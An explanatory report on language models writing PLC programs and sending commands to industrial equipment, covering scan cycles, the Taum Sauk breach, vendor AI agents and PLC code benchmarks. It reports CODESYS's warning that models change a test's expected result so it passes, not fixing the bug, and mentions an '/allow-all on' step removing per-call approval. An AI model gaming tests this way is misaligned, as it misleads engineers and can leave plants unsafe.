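# Language Models Writing Code and Commands for Industrial Control Systems

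## How industrial control works and where a language model can enter

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the burners of a boiler or the air conditioning of an office block. The 2023 security guide from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the wider term operational technology (OT) for hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. OT relies heavily on the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as motors and valves. Engineers have written PLC programs by hand for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them from a description in ordinary language, and some software lets a model send commands to running equipment.

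An error in an industrial control system differs from one in office software because a motor or valve acts on it, possibly with people nearby. NIST puts the life of typical OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computing, so a mistake can stay in service for a long time. Operators often can't fix a problem by restarting the system, because many processes run continuously and outages must be planned days or weeks ahead.

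### One scan of a pumping station

A small pumping station, for example, has two pumps that fill a tank 3.6 metres deep. A level sensor measures the water depth. A separate probe at 3.4 metres, the high-level cutoff, detects only whether it is wet or dry. Pump 1 should start when the level falls below 2.0 metres, and pump 2 should join it below 1.5 metres. Both should stop above 3.0 metres. That stopping level is a setpoint, a target value that the operator can change without changing the program. If the probe stays wet for two seconds, the normal level control has failed and both pumps must stop. The two-second wait keeps a splash from shutting the station down.

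In Structured Text, the text-based language for PLCs, the heart of the program might look like this:

```
IF Level < 2.0 THEN Pump1 := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Level < 1.5 THEN Pump2 := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Level > StopLevel THEN Pump1 := FALSE; Pump2 := FALSE; END_IF;
HighTimer(IN := HighProbe, PT := T#2s);
IF HighTimer.Q THEN Pump1 := FALSE; Pump2 := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The sign `:=` stores a value. `HighTimer` is a standard timer whose output, `Q`, becomes true once its input has stayed true for the preset time.

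The PLC runs these lines over and over, and each pass is called a scan. The controller first copies the state of all its inputs into memory, then runs the program from top to bottom against that copy, and finally passes the results to the outputs. In Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the company's S7-1500 controllers, an example program takes between 7 and 12 milliseconds per scan. These controllers limit each scan to 150 milliseconds by default. If a scan overruns, the controller calls an error routine. It stops if the engineer has not loaded one, or if the scan is still unfinished after a second period of the same length. Under Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules*, the controller instead finishes the late scan and sets an overrun flag, so a badly written loop that halts a Siemens controller may only slow a Rockwell one.

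In a scan with the water at 2.5 metres, pump 1 running and the probe dry, none of the conditions is true. No line assigns anything to `Pump1`, so it keeps the value TRUE from an earlier scan and the pump keeps running. If the tank had been draining from 3.0 metres, `Pump1` would have been FALSE, and the pump would have stayed off at the same 2.5 metres. The same inputs can produce opposite outputs because the program depends on its stored state. Engineers want this because without a gap between the starting and stopping levels, the pump would switch on and off every few seconds.

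The timer is a second way that earlier scans affect the output. A test that wets the probe for one second, roughly a hundred scans, ends before the cutoff can act, so it cannot check the cutoff. For these reasons, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* that a test of PLC code must specify the sequence of inputs, the starting values, the passage of time and the scans at which the outputs are checked.

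The order of the statements also matters. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 1.8 metres while the tank keeps filling. The first line now sets `Pump1` to TRUE on every scan. Once the probe has been wet for two seconds, the last line sets it to FALSE. Outputs change only at the end of the scan, so the pump receives the last value and stops. If the two cutoff lines were at the top instead, the level rule would overwrite their FALSE with TRUE and the tank would overflow. Both versions compile, and they behave identically while the level sensor works, because the 3.0-metre rule stops the pumps long before the water reaches the probe. They differ only when the sensor fails, which is the case the cutoff is meant to handle. San José State University's *Lab Exercise 02* teaches the same rule with two push buttons that control one output, which takes the value written last.

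Language models do make this mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a program that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote for a shift register, a row of four stored bits that all move one place at each trigger. A correct program moves the last bit first. GPT-4o's program moved the first bit first, so the new value was copied into all four bits in one scan, and the output was 0000 instead of 0111. A reset two scans later hid the error, and the program finished with the right outputs. At typical scan times the fault lasted perhaps 20 milliseconds, too short to affect a pump motor but long enough to latch an alarm or advance a counter.

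### The Taum Sauk reservoir

A real pumping station running human-written code failed in much the same way in 2005. The Taum Sauk project in Missouri pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir and later releases it through turbines. On the morning of 14 December, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. The overflow eroded the dam and opened a breach about 200 metres wide, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The water destroyed a park superintendent's home and caught motorists on the road below. This account comes from *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by an investigation team at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

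The main level sensors were reading low because their housing had come loose from the dam. Two probes near the top should have caught this, and in the original program either one could stop the pumps. After several false trips, which staff attributed to waves, the program was changed to wait 60 seconds and then also to require both probes to be wet at once. Staff had also raised the probes above the lowest part of the wall. Water reached the lower probe that morning, but the condition requiring both was never met, so the emergency stop never ran. FERC found that if either probe could have stopped the pumps after a ten-second delay, the lower one would still have shut them down and kept at least another 9 centimetres of water from going over the wall.

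The owner, AmerenUE, later found that the program for the second pump also contained an error. It referred to a signal by a name that was missing two letters, so it could never have read the probes. That pump happened to have stopped some minutes earlier. All of these edits compiled and ran. The plant had no formal procedure for changing its PLC code, and whoever made a change decided which tests were necessary.

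### The layers around the controller

Structured Text is one of the languages that the International Electrotechnical Commission defines in its standard IEC 61131-3. The current edition, from IEC (2025), also covers two graphical languages, ladder diagram and function block diagram, and a chart notation for dividing a program into steps. A ladder diagram looks like the relay wiring that PLCs replaced. Horizontal rungs run between two vertical rails, and each rung has its conditions on the left and the output they switch on the right. Each instruction passes a true or false value along the rung to the next. Stored state also matters. According to Rockwell Automation's *Ladder Diagram Rung Condition*, when someone switches a controller from "Program" to "Run", it first makes a special pass to reset every value not marked for keeping. A model that produces text can write Structured Text more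 easily than it can produce a drawing.

A PLC is usually part of a larger system. A water company may have dozens of stations, which its operators monitor through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings from many controllers and sends commands back. In an example from NIST, a control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed. Building automation applies the same principles to heating, ventilation, lighting, fire systems and door locks. When a room's temperature moves outside its setpoints, a controller signals a box in the air duct to let more or less air through.

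Engineers commonly sort all this equipment using the Purdue model, which has levels running from the machinery up to the office. The table follows the version in the joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies.

| Level | What sits there | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, high-level probe, pumps |
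| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision, including SCADA and operator screens | The screen with the water level, the alarms and the stopping level |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including databases of past readings | Levels and pump hours for the whole works |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance planning, billing, email |

NIST recommends firewall rules that prevent a device at level 4 from communicating directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. A chatbot used on an office computer runs at level 4 or outside the company, so in a plant with such rules its output can reach those lower levels only by a deliberate, indirect route.

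Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system with its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, and engineers grade its reliability in four safety integrity levels. It is separate so that a fault in the ordinary controller should not affect it. According to NIST, designers used to keep such systems physically apart from the ordinary control system, though some newer products combine the two and let them communicate. The pumping station's cutoff is not a safety instrumented system, because it shares a PLC with the level control and one bad program can disable both. A proper safety system would connect its own probe to a device that cuts power to the pumps whatever the PLC does.

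### Four routes from a model to the equipment

**Code drafted offline.** An engineer asks a chatbot for the tank program, reads the answer and copies it into the engineering software. The model has no connection to the plant, so its output must pass the engineer's judgement, the compiler and any tests the engineer runs before it is transferred to the controller and can affect the pumps. The compiler will catch a missing semicolon but will pass the version with the cutoff in the wrong place, so the result depends on whether the engineer thinks to ask what happens when the level sensor sticks.

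**Code written by an agent inside the engineering software.** An agent is a language model that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Here it can open the project, write code, compile it, read the error messages and try again. The engineer then reviews a finished set of changes, which may span many parts of the project, rather than pasting in a fragment they requested. The barriers are the agent's permissions, the compiler and the engineer who accepts the work. The code cannot affect the plant until a person or an automated system loads it.

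Engineers call transferring a program to a controller a download, and its effects vary by make. CODESYS, a widely used PLC programming package, asks the user to confirm, stops the running program and loads the new one (CODESYS, *Execution of a download*). With Beckhoff, the program keeps running, but every variable not marked as persistent returns to its initial value (Beckhoff, *Execution of a Download*). Suppose the pumping station receives a Beckhoff download while the water is at 2.5 metres and pump 1 is running. If `Pump1` is an ordinary variable that starts as FALSE, the pump stops and stays off until the water falls below 2.0 metres.

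The alternative is an online change, which loads only the modified parts and leaves the program running with its stored values. Beckhoff's *Performing an Online Change* warns that this can damage machines and endanger lives, partly because start-up routines, such as moving a machine to its reference position, do not run again. ABB recommends the full download because it gives a defined starting state, and recommends online changes only for minor edits.

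A confirmation box protects the plant only if a person answers it. As a stronger barrier, NIST also recommends keeping the key switch on PLCs and safety systems at "Run" except while someone is programming them. On many controllers, this blocks new programs until someone walks to the cabinet and turns the key.

A language model can send a setpoint or command to running equipment without compiling a program or downloading it to the controller. The key switch usually doesn't prevent this, since operators routinely change setpoints with the key at "Run". A new value can take effect at the next scan.

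Models increasingly reach equipment in this way through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software that Anthropic released in November 2024. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes it as the standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A program called a server publishes a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the call and returns the result. A server for the pumping station might offer functions to read the level, stop a pump or set `StopLevel`.

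The application's developer decides whether a person must approve each call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't require any particular form of interaction. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The application on the model's side must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that this application ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

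Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, an article by a working controls engineer, puts the delay that MCP adds at 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the control loop in the hardware must stay below 10. The model can therefore choose targets, but the PLC still has to run the control loop. MCP's translation layer also seems to be a weaker safeguard than the article suggests. An agent cannot reach a machine without it, but a layer that correctly turns "Stop motor 3" into a register address will do the same for a command that should never have been sent. The protection comes from the checks that engineers put behind the layer, which the article also mentions. For example, a PLC can test an incoming value before acting on it.

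The pumping station program above has no such check. If a model sets `StopLevel` to 4.0 metres in a tank 3.6 metres deep, the PLC accepts the number and the pumps run until the probe has been wet for two seconds. This emergency cutoff prevents an overflow, but it now ends every filling, so the tank will overflow if that one probe sticks at dry. One more line of code, rejecting any `StopLevel` above 3.2 metres, would prevent this whether the number came from a model or an operator.

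## What vendors' products let a model do

Siemens, CODESYS, Beckhoff and Rockwell Automation all make software for programming PLCs, and each now offers or has announced a way for a language model to work inside it. Most of these products let the model edit a project on the engineering computer and leave a person to download it to the PLC. Beckhoff has also announced a product that would carry out commands on a running machine. The vendors' manuals and press releases are good evidence of what a product lets a model do, but much weaker evidence of how well the model does it. The performance figures come from the vendors' own pilots and estimates, and the vendors don't explain how they measured them.

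### Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent

Engineers program Siemens' factory controllers in a package called TIA Portal. In January 2026 Siemens was still promoting an earlier assistant for it, which *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026) presented as a way to write Structured Text, test code and documentation within seconds. Its successor, the Eigen Engineering Agent, went on general release in April. In the launch announcement, Siemens described a shift "from AI that makes suggestions to AI that actually completes work".

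Eigen can read a whole TIA Portal project, including the code, the data structures and the way the parts connect. Siemens says it can change Structured Text, ladder diagrams, tests, operator screens, hardware and network settings, and the parameters of drives, the units that control a motor's speed and torque. A drive parameter can matter as much as a line of code. If the pumping station used drives, a wrong speed limit could keep the pumps from filling the tank, and an engineer who reviewed only the Structured Text would miss the error.

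Since June, Eigen has also been able to generate a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine. It can read electrical design files and create the matching devices and signal names. According to Siemens, it detects inconsistencies and "resolves or flags them", but the company doesn't say when it does one or the other. A check of this kind might have caught the misspelt signal name at Taum Sauk. But if the drawing shows the high-level probe on one input and the program reads another, either could be right, and someone may have to open the cabinet to find out. An agent that resolved the conflict by itself could connect the cutoff to the wrong signal.

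Before presenting its work, Eigen compares the result with the project's requirements and revises it until it rates the work ready for review. Siemens calls the output "validated", although Eigen both wrote and checked it. The company's documentation makes weaker claims than its press releases. According to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a post on an automation blog, Siemens states that it cannot guarantee that the code is fully correct in syntax or meaning, and that engineers must check it.

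Antomatix also describes Eigen as a cloud service, so information about the project leaves the engineering computer. Isoketo, who works for Siemens, said the company would process customers' input to the earlier assistant in the cloud but not store it there.

In November 2026 Siemens extended Eigen to PCS 7, its control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Engineers configure the system from spreadsheets that describe thousands of sensors, valves and pumps. They copy the data into it largely by hand, which can take weeks or months. For each item, Eigen picks a template, creates a chart of control logic from it, names the chart and fills in values such as alarm limits and units. It then checks the chart against the engineering data and the customer's standards, verifies the signal addresses and flags missing connections.

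This should catch copying errors, but an error in the spreadsheet itself is harder to catch. If someone had typed the pumping station's high-level alarm as 34 metres instead of 3.4, Eigen could copy the wrong number and it would still match the spreadsheet. Only a separate rule about plausible values would catch the mistake.

Siemens states the limits of the PCS 7 version more clearly than those of the factory version. The PCS 7 agent works apart from the running plant, engineers approve all results, and changes go through the plant's established testing and approval procedures before reaching production. The product page for the factory version doesn't mention safety programs or downloads to a controller, so it's unclear whether Eigen can edit safety logic there.

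### The CODESYS loop

CODESYS lets customers connect a model of their choice to its software. Its MCP server, released on 28 April 2026, gives any compatible AI application tools for reading and editing a CODESYS project. The company has validated the server with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Customers who want to keep their code in-house can use a model that runs on their own computers.

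The white paper CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* follows an engineer who asks a model for a function block that performs "two-point control with hysteresis". A function block is a reusable piece of PLC code with its own memory. Two-point control with hysteresis is what the pumping station does: it switches a pump on below one level and off above a higher one. The work goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the project's structure and the list of libraries that the application already uses.
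2. It creates the function block, with its variables and its code, in a single operation.
3. It puts the block to use, either by editing the main program or by adding a program call to the task that the controller runs.
4. It calls a tool named `check_for_errors`, which returns the compiler's messages with the location and line number of each error. If the engineer has set static analysis to run after each compilation, those warnings arrive in the same reply. Static analysis checks the text of a program against rules without running it, and CODESYS offers more than 100 of them.
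5. The model corrects the code and calls the tool again, until the code compiles and passes the rules.

The loop deals well with a common fault, in which a model working from memory invents a library function or guesses at its inputs. Here the model can look up the real functions and their inputs, and the compiler rejects any function that doesn't exist. But neither the compiler nor static analysis runs the program, so a model could finish the loop with the pumping station's cutoff in the wrong place. The engineer needs a separate test that simulates a stuck sensor to find that error.

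CODESYS is less clear about how much the engineer controls during the cycle. It writes that the cycle "runs automatically" while the engineer watches and can step in. Later in the same paper, it says its software can't yet carry out multi-step work without human confirmation at each step. These statements could both be true if the AI application asks the engineer to approve every tool call while the model decides what to do next, but CODESYS doesn't say whether it works this way. MCP lets the AI application's developer decide whether to require approval, so the engineer's control may differ between customers.

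The write tools take effect at once, and one of them deletes objects from the project. CODESYS 3, the current generation of the software, has only limited undo. CODESYS therefore strongly recommends that engineers store the project as files in a version control system such as Git before connecting a model. Git keeps every saved state of the files, so an engineer can compare versions and restore an earlier one.

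CODESYS also says this gives a complete audit trail of which changes a person made and which a model made, but that depends on how people save the changes. Git records the name attached to each saved change, so if an engineer edits a block after the model and saves both sets of changes together, the history will show one author.

An engineer who only wants an explanation of an old project can switch off the write tools in the AI application. When Antomatix tested Eigen, the blogger planted a fault in a conveyor program that let the motor run only if the start and stop signals were both true, then asked the agent to find the cause without changing anything yet. Switching off the write tools is more reliable than such a request, because a model could fail to follow the request but could not change the project without the tools.

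The tools that CODESYS describes let a model work only on the project. They don't let it download a program to a controller, and tools for monitoring and debugging a connected controller are still only planned. The model can read programs in graphical languages such as ladder diagram but can write only Structured Text.

### Mistakes in CODESYS's own pilots

Of the four companies, CODESYS discloses the most about errors. It reports four recurring problems in model-written Structured Text from its internal pilots, but doesn't say how often they occurred.

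- **Duplicated logic.** The model writes the same control logic into several programs instead of creating one shared block, and the copies drift apart as people edit them. If a works has ten pumping stations and an engineer corrects the cutoff in nine, the tenth keeps the fault.
- **Scattered initial values.** The model sets a variable's starting value in several places. An engineer who lowers `StopLevel` from 3.0 to 2.8 metres in one of them may find the old value back after a restart.
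- **Wrongly parameterised library blocks.** The model guesses what inputs a block takes instead of looking them up. The code compiles if the data types happen to match. For example, a block that expects a lower and then an upper limit, both plain numbers, will accept them in the wrong order.
- **Hard-coded constants.** The model writes a number directly into the code, where the people who commission the machine can't see or adjust it. The short pumping station program has this flaw too: an operator can change `StopLevel`, but the starting levels of 2.0 and 1.5 metres are fixed in the text.

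Only the library error is likely to cause trouble on the first day. The other three may cause no problems until the program is changed, perhaps years later and by a different person, so a short acceptance test would probably miss them. CODESYS suggests that engineers write a static analysis rule or a test for each pattern. It also warns that conventions that exist only as verbal agreements or wiki pages erode faster when a model writes the code than when people do, because the model takes the easiest path.

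CODESYS also warns that models tend to change a test's expected result so that it passes, instead of fixing the bug that made it fail. For example, in one test of the pumping station, the level sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, the probe stays wet for three seconds, and `Pump1` should be FALSE. If the cutoff lines are in the wrong place, `Pump1` is TRUE and the test fails. A model can make it pass by moving the two lines or by changing the expected value to TRUE. After the second edit, all the project's tests pass, but one of them now requires the tank to overflow. CODESYS tells engineers to watch closely whenever a model corrects a test.

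CODESYS nevertheless regards thorough tests as a precondition for using a model at all, because it considers a model's changes often too complex for a person to vouch for without other checks. It sells a test manager and a static analysis tool, so it has an interest in saying this, but admitting that engineers can't reliably check the changes by reading them doesn't help it sell its MCP server. If CODESYS is right, the engineer's approval, which Siemens and Beckhoff present as the main safeguard, protects a plant less than their announcements suggest.

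### Beckhoff and Rockwell Automation

Beckhoff's TwinCAT CoAgent for Engineering works inside the company's TwinCAT programming environment, where it suggests Structured Text code, configures input and output modules, and draws operator screens from sketches. Beckhoff promises in *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026) that engineers review and approve every result before CoAgent applies it. Customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or others, or run one locally with no outside connection. They can also connect CoAgent through MCP to their own sources, such as maintenance records or business planning software.

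It is hard to tell how far the product has reached customers. Beckhoff issued that release in June 2026, presenting the product as finished and reporting results from pilot deployments. But an undated catalogue page, Beckhoff's *TE1700*, lists it as a "product announcement", with a release date on request.

A second version, CoAgent for Operations, would work on running machines. Beckhoff's *AI for the entire automation process* says it reads live variables, process values and log files, and that operators talk to it through the machine's own screen. It can form a hypothesis about a fault, check it against operating data and recommend a repair. Beckhoff's *TF1700* also lists the "execution of TwinCAT commands" directly from the chat among its properties. Beckhoff doesn't name the commands, and a plant would need to know whether a sentence typed at the operator's screen can only acknowledge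 an alarm or also start a motor. Beckhoff states that the responsible specialists confirm and approve all AI-generated results before execution.

This version has been slow to arrive. In November 2025, Beckhoff announced in *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* that CoAgent "can now also be used directly in machine operation". But seven months later it called the same module an upcoming extension, and its catalogue still lists the module as an announcement.

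Rockwell Automation's Copilot for FactoryTalk Design Studio can write ladder diagrams and Structured Text. A user must first switch on the Copilot's access to the project, and can then ask it to create a program, rename the signals in a routine, schedule the program to run in a particular task, allocate the program to a controller, or undo the Copilot's last change. Allocation sets which controller the program belongs to. Downloading is a separate step, and Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot* doesn't list a command for it.

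The help page also warns that Copilot works from its own representation of the project, so the user must send an update command after editing anything by hand. Otherwise, answers may be wrong or requests may fail. Suppose an engineer moves the pumping station's cutoff lines to the end of the program and forgets the command. If the engineer then asks whether the pumps will stop if the level sensor sticks, Copilot may answer for the old version.

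Rockwell Automation states that Copilot can explain safety-related code and device settings but can't modify them, a limit the other vendors don't mention in their descriptions. An engineer could still ask for similar logic in an ordinary program and copy it into the safety code by hand.

On 21 October 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a broader product, FactoryTalk Conductor, which coordinates several AI agents and software tools in response to plain-language requests. *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that at launch it will connect to the company's main PLC programming software, its tool for operator screens, Logix Echo, which emulates a controller in software, and Emulate3D, which simulates machinery. The last two could make up for a weakness of the CODESYS loop. An agent that can run its program against a simulated tank might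 discover that the cutoff fails, if someone thinks to simulate a stuck sensor.

Engineers can also connect a general-purpose coding agent to their projects. TechIndustryX's *Bring AI coding agents into TwinCAT engineering* offers an independent plug-in that lets such agents read existing TwinCAT code, generate routine parts of a program and search Beckhoff's documentation. The installation steps for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool include the command `/allow-all on`, which lets the agent use its tools without asking permission each time. This turns off the nearest equivalent to a person's approval of every result, which Beckhoff presents as a basic feature of CoAgent.

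The table compares the vendors' products. "Not stated" means only that the vendor's description is silent on the point.

| Product | Model can read | Model can change | Compile, download or command | Person's approval | Safety programs | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Eigen, factory version | Whole project, uploaded documents, electrical design files | Structured Text, ladder, tests, screens, hardware, networks, drives | Fixes compile errors; download not stated | Engineer reviews finished work | Not stated | Siemens' cloud |
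| Siemens Eigen, PCS 7 version | Control charts, engineering lists | Control charts and their settings | Works apart from the running plant | Engineers approve all results | Not stated | Not stated |
| CODESYS MCP Server | Text and graphical code, devices, libraries | Structured Text, folders, library references, task assignments | Runs the compiler; no download tool described | Engineer can intervene; unclear whether each step needs approval | Not stated | Customer's choice, cloud or local |
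| Beckhoff CoAgent for Engineering | Project, libraries, documentation | Structured Text, input and output settings, screens | Not stated | Every result, before CoAgent applies it | Not stated | Customer's choice, cloud or local |
| Beckhoff CoAgent for Operations (announced) | Live variables, logs, documentation | Reports and service records | TwinCAT commands from the chat | Specialists approve before execution | Not stated | Customer's choice, cloud or local |
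| Rockwell Automation Copilot | Project, help pages | Ladder, Structured Text, signal names, task schedule | Allocates programs to controllers; no download listed | Not stated; user can undo | Can explain, cannot modify | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service |

### Speed claims and the number of users

Siemens claims that Eigen completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 50 percent greater efficiency and up to 80 percent higher "solution quality". Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) attributes these figures to pilot tests at more than 100 companies. Siemens doesn't define solution quality. It could mean fewer faults, closer adherence to a style guide or better ratings from participating engineers, and only the first would help a plant much in judging safety. Siemens is more careful about PCS 7, describing its expected savings of 20 to 60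 percent on specific tasks as an initial estimate.

Beckhoff makes a smaller claim, that productivity rose by 20 to 30 percent in internal tests and pilots. It singles out documentation, maintenance and getting to know existing code. That seems plausible, since a wrong explanation wastes an engineer's time but doesn't by itself operate any equipment.

The number of users is also unclear. At the launch in April, Siemens wrote that it had "piloted" Eigen with over 100 companies in 19 countries. In June, it gave the same figures but wrote that the companies "are using" Eigen. By November, Siemens reported that the number of paid licences had more than tripled between July and October, and that customers in over 30 countries were using the technology. But it didn't give the starting number of licences, so the size of the increase is unclear.

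The launch announcement named CASMT, a Chinese firm that builds production lines for electric vehicles, as a customer that had brought its products to market faster with Eigen. Siemens' *Automation made easy with AI-assisted engineering* describes the project as a proof of concept. CASMT and Siemens engineers built a scaled-down demonstration line for electromechanical brakes, which packs the functions of 30 to 50 workstations into one machine. The first version took under two months, and a few weeks of redesign followed. The line is a physical machine with robots and screwdrivers, so it is stronger evidence than a coding exercise, but it doesn't have to run every day as a factory does. Siemens adds that engineers remain fully responsible for validation.

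Siemens says another named customer, Prism Systems in the United States, has been "exploring" the use of Eigen to generate Structured Text. Prism builds automation for warehouses, car plants, food factories and paper mills. With a single licence, such a firm could put model-written code into dozens of plants, or into none if its engineers are still experimenting. One licence can also cover several users. For a preview of Eigen's predecessor, Siemens let a customer assign three people to one licence, provided that only one worked at a time.

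In these documents, Siemens, CODESYS, Beckhoff and Rockwell Automation don't report how many plants run model-written code or what its defect rate is. Counting the plants would require a record of which programs downloaded to controllers contain such code. Calculating a defect rate would also require a record of the faults found later and of who or what wrote the lines responsible. Even complete sales records from all four vendors wouldn't show how many plants run model-written code, because an engineer can paste a routine from an ordinary chatbot into a project without using any of their AI products.

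## Benchmark tests of model-written PLC programs

The vendors don't publish defect rates, but researchers have tested how often models write correct PLC programs. In a benchmark, every model gets the same written tasks and a computer scores the answers. The scores depend heavily on what the computer checks. In CycleBench (October 2026), 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% produced the right outputs. Studies that check only whether programs compile, or only compare text, cannot detect that difference.

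### Scoring the text

The easiest measure to run compares the text of a model's program with a reference program. BLEU, the usual score, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many short sequences of words the two texts share. If a model puts the pumping station's two cutoff lines at the top of the program, every line still matches the reference and the score stays high, but the tank can overflow. A correct program scores low if its variable names differ from those in the reference.

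BLEU can also rank models in the wrong order. *Multi-Hardware Benchmarking of Open-Source Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested ten models on Instruction List, an older PLC language that resembles assembly code. The current IEC standard no longer includes it, but many Mitsubishi controllers still run it. With three solved examples in each request, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 on BLEU and a 122-billion-parameter model scored 0.06. But 96% of the larger model's answers passed a check of their instructions and operands, compared with 85% of the smaller model's.

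That check also had faults. Most answers from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, began with a sentence such as "To design the traffic light control logic". The checker read the first word as `TO`, an instruction that needs four operands, which caused 214 of the model's 243 failures. Only 93% of the reference answers passed, because 19 of them contained an explanation but no code, so the 122-billion-parameter model scored higher than they did. The solved examples came from the same 285 questions as the test. Sixty of these were traffic-light tasks that differed only in their timer settings, so a model could score well by copying a nearly identical answer. The researchers also acknowledge that a program with the start button on the wrong input passes every check.

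In some studies, people or other models judge the code. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compared 21 ways of wording a request on 25 industrial cases, using BLEU, scores from language models and reviews by human experts. Structured Text programs received near-perfect scores, and the structure of the request affected the results more than the choice of model did. The study didn't run the programs, so the scores show only that the code looked right to a reader.

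### Programs that compile

Compiling the code is a more reliable test, but it only checks whether the code is valid. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) describes an assistant for Mitsubishi's dialect of Structured Text, aimed partly at plants that don't let their code leave the site. Each version received 100 requests. When the assistant could look up Mitsubishi's documentation, GPT-5's code compiled in 87% of cases, GPT-4.1's in 73% and a small local model's in 86%. Without the documentation, GPT-4.1 fell to 38% and the local model to 73%. The local model's 73% is the relevant figure for a plant with no outside connection, because the look-up relied on an OpenAI model.

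The local model's score overstates its quality. Kersting and colleagues trained it on programs written by GPT-4.1, keeping only those that the Mitsubishi compiler accepted. Users preferred GPT-4.1. The local model often wrote incoherent logic, used functions wrongly and left useless empty arrays, but these faults did not stop the code from compiling.

*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a method can produce programs that usually compile but often don't work. The method looks up similar solved programs and the vendor's own functions, writes the code, and repairs it using error messages from Siemens' or CODESYS's software. In a test on 914 tasks from three collections, more than 90% of its programs compiled in each collection. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only 15% by itself on Siemens' library of general functions and 58% on the CODESYS tasks.

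They then ran the programs for the 71 tasks on which a rival method, MapCoder, had also produced code that compiled, so these tasks are probably easier than average. AutoPLC's programs passed all their tests on 35 of them, and MapCoder's on 34. AutoPLC's look-up and repair steps therefore helped a great deal with the vendors' dialects, but there is little sign that they made the control logic more accurate.

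Human reviewers were more favorable. Five people with PLC experience gave AutoPLC's compiled programs average ratings of 4.18 out of 5 for correctness and 4.53 for safety. They also found real problems. One noticed that an interlock between a motor's forward and reverse directions relied on the state of a button, although the relay takes time to move. But another wrote that a program could "still be deployed as-is" when it hadn't compiled. This supports CODESYS's doubts about how well engineers can check model-written code by reading it.

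Graphical languages are harder for models. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a TU Dresden comparison from June 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3. It measured how many programs CODESYS could import, how many compiled and how many passed functional tests. The models wrote working Structured Text for a wide range of tasks, but made more mistakes in function block diagrams, where many references and connections in the file must be consistent. Solved examples and instructions to reason step by step improved the results.

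*Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (Zhang and de Sousa, 2025) used a small OpenAI model to turn ladder diagrams into sequential function charts, the IEC notation that divides a program into steps. After extra training, 79% of the model's charts on the most varied set compiled and had the right structure. The share with the right structure fell as programs got larger, but the share that compiled showed no such trend.

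Ogundare (2026), in *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, had a model translate a Rockwell ladder program into Siemens' format. The model got 35 of 41 branches (85%) right. Even an accurate score like this can mislead, because a single wrong branch can start a motor at the wrong time.

### CycleBench

Chen and colleagues designed CycleBench to measure what a program does. It has 301 Structured Text tasks, each with a written requirement, a list of inputs and outputs, and a reference program that the models don't see. The researchers collected the reference programs from GitHub, earlier benchmarks and example libraries. The typical task has two inputs, two outputs and 29 lines of code, so it is a little larger than the pumping station program.

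Each task also has hidden scenarios, which are lists of input values for a series of scans. CycleBench has 684 scenarios with 61,424 scans in total. It runs the model's program and the reference with the same inputs, starting values and simulated clock, and the model's program fails the task if any output differs from the reference after any scan.

Chen and colleagues tested eight models in September 2026. Each model wrote programs both directly from the requirements and through simplified versions of three published methods, AutoPLC, LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed. About one in seven of the programs that compiled failed when CycleBench ran them. The table gives the results for direct requests.

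| Model | Compiled (%) | Passed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.68 | 84.39 | 12.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.70 | 82.72 | 7.97 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.04 | 79.73 | 9.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.04 | 78.07 | 10.96 |
| GPT-4o | 84.39 | 72.76 | 11.63 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.40 | 71.10 | 9.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.07 | 69.77 | 10.30 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.10 | 58.47 | 10.63 |
| All eight | 84.93 | 74.63 | 10.30 |

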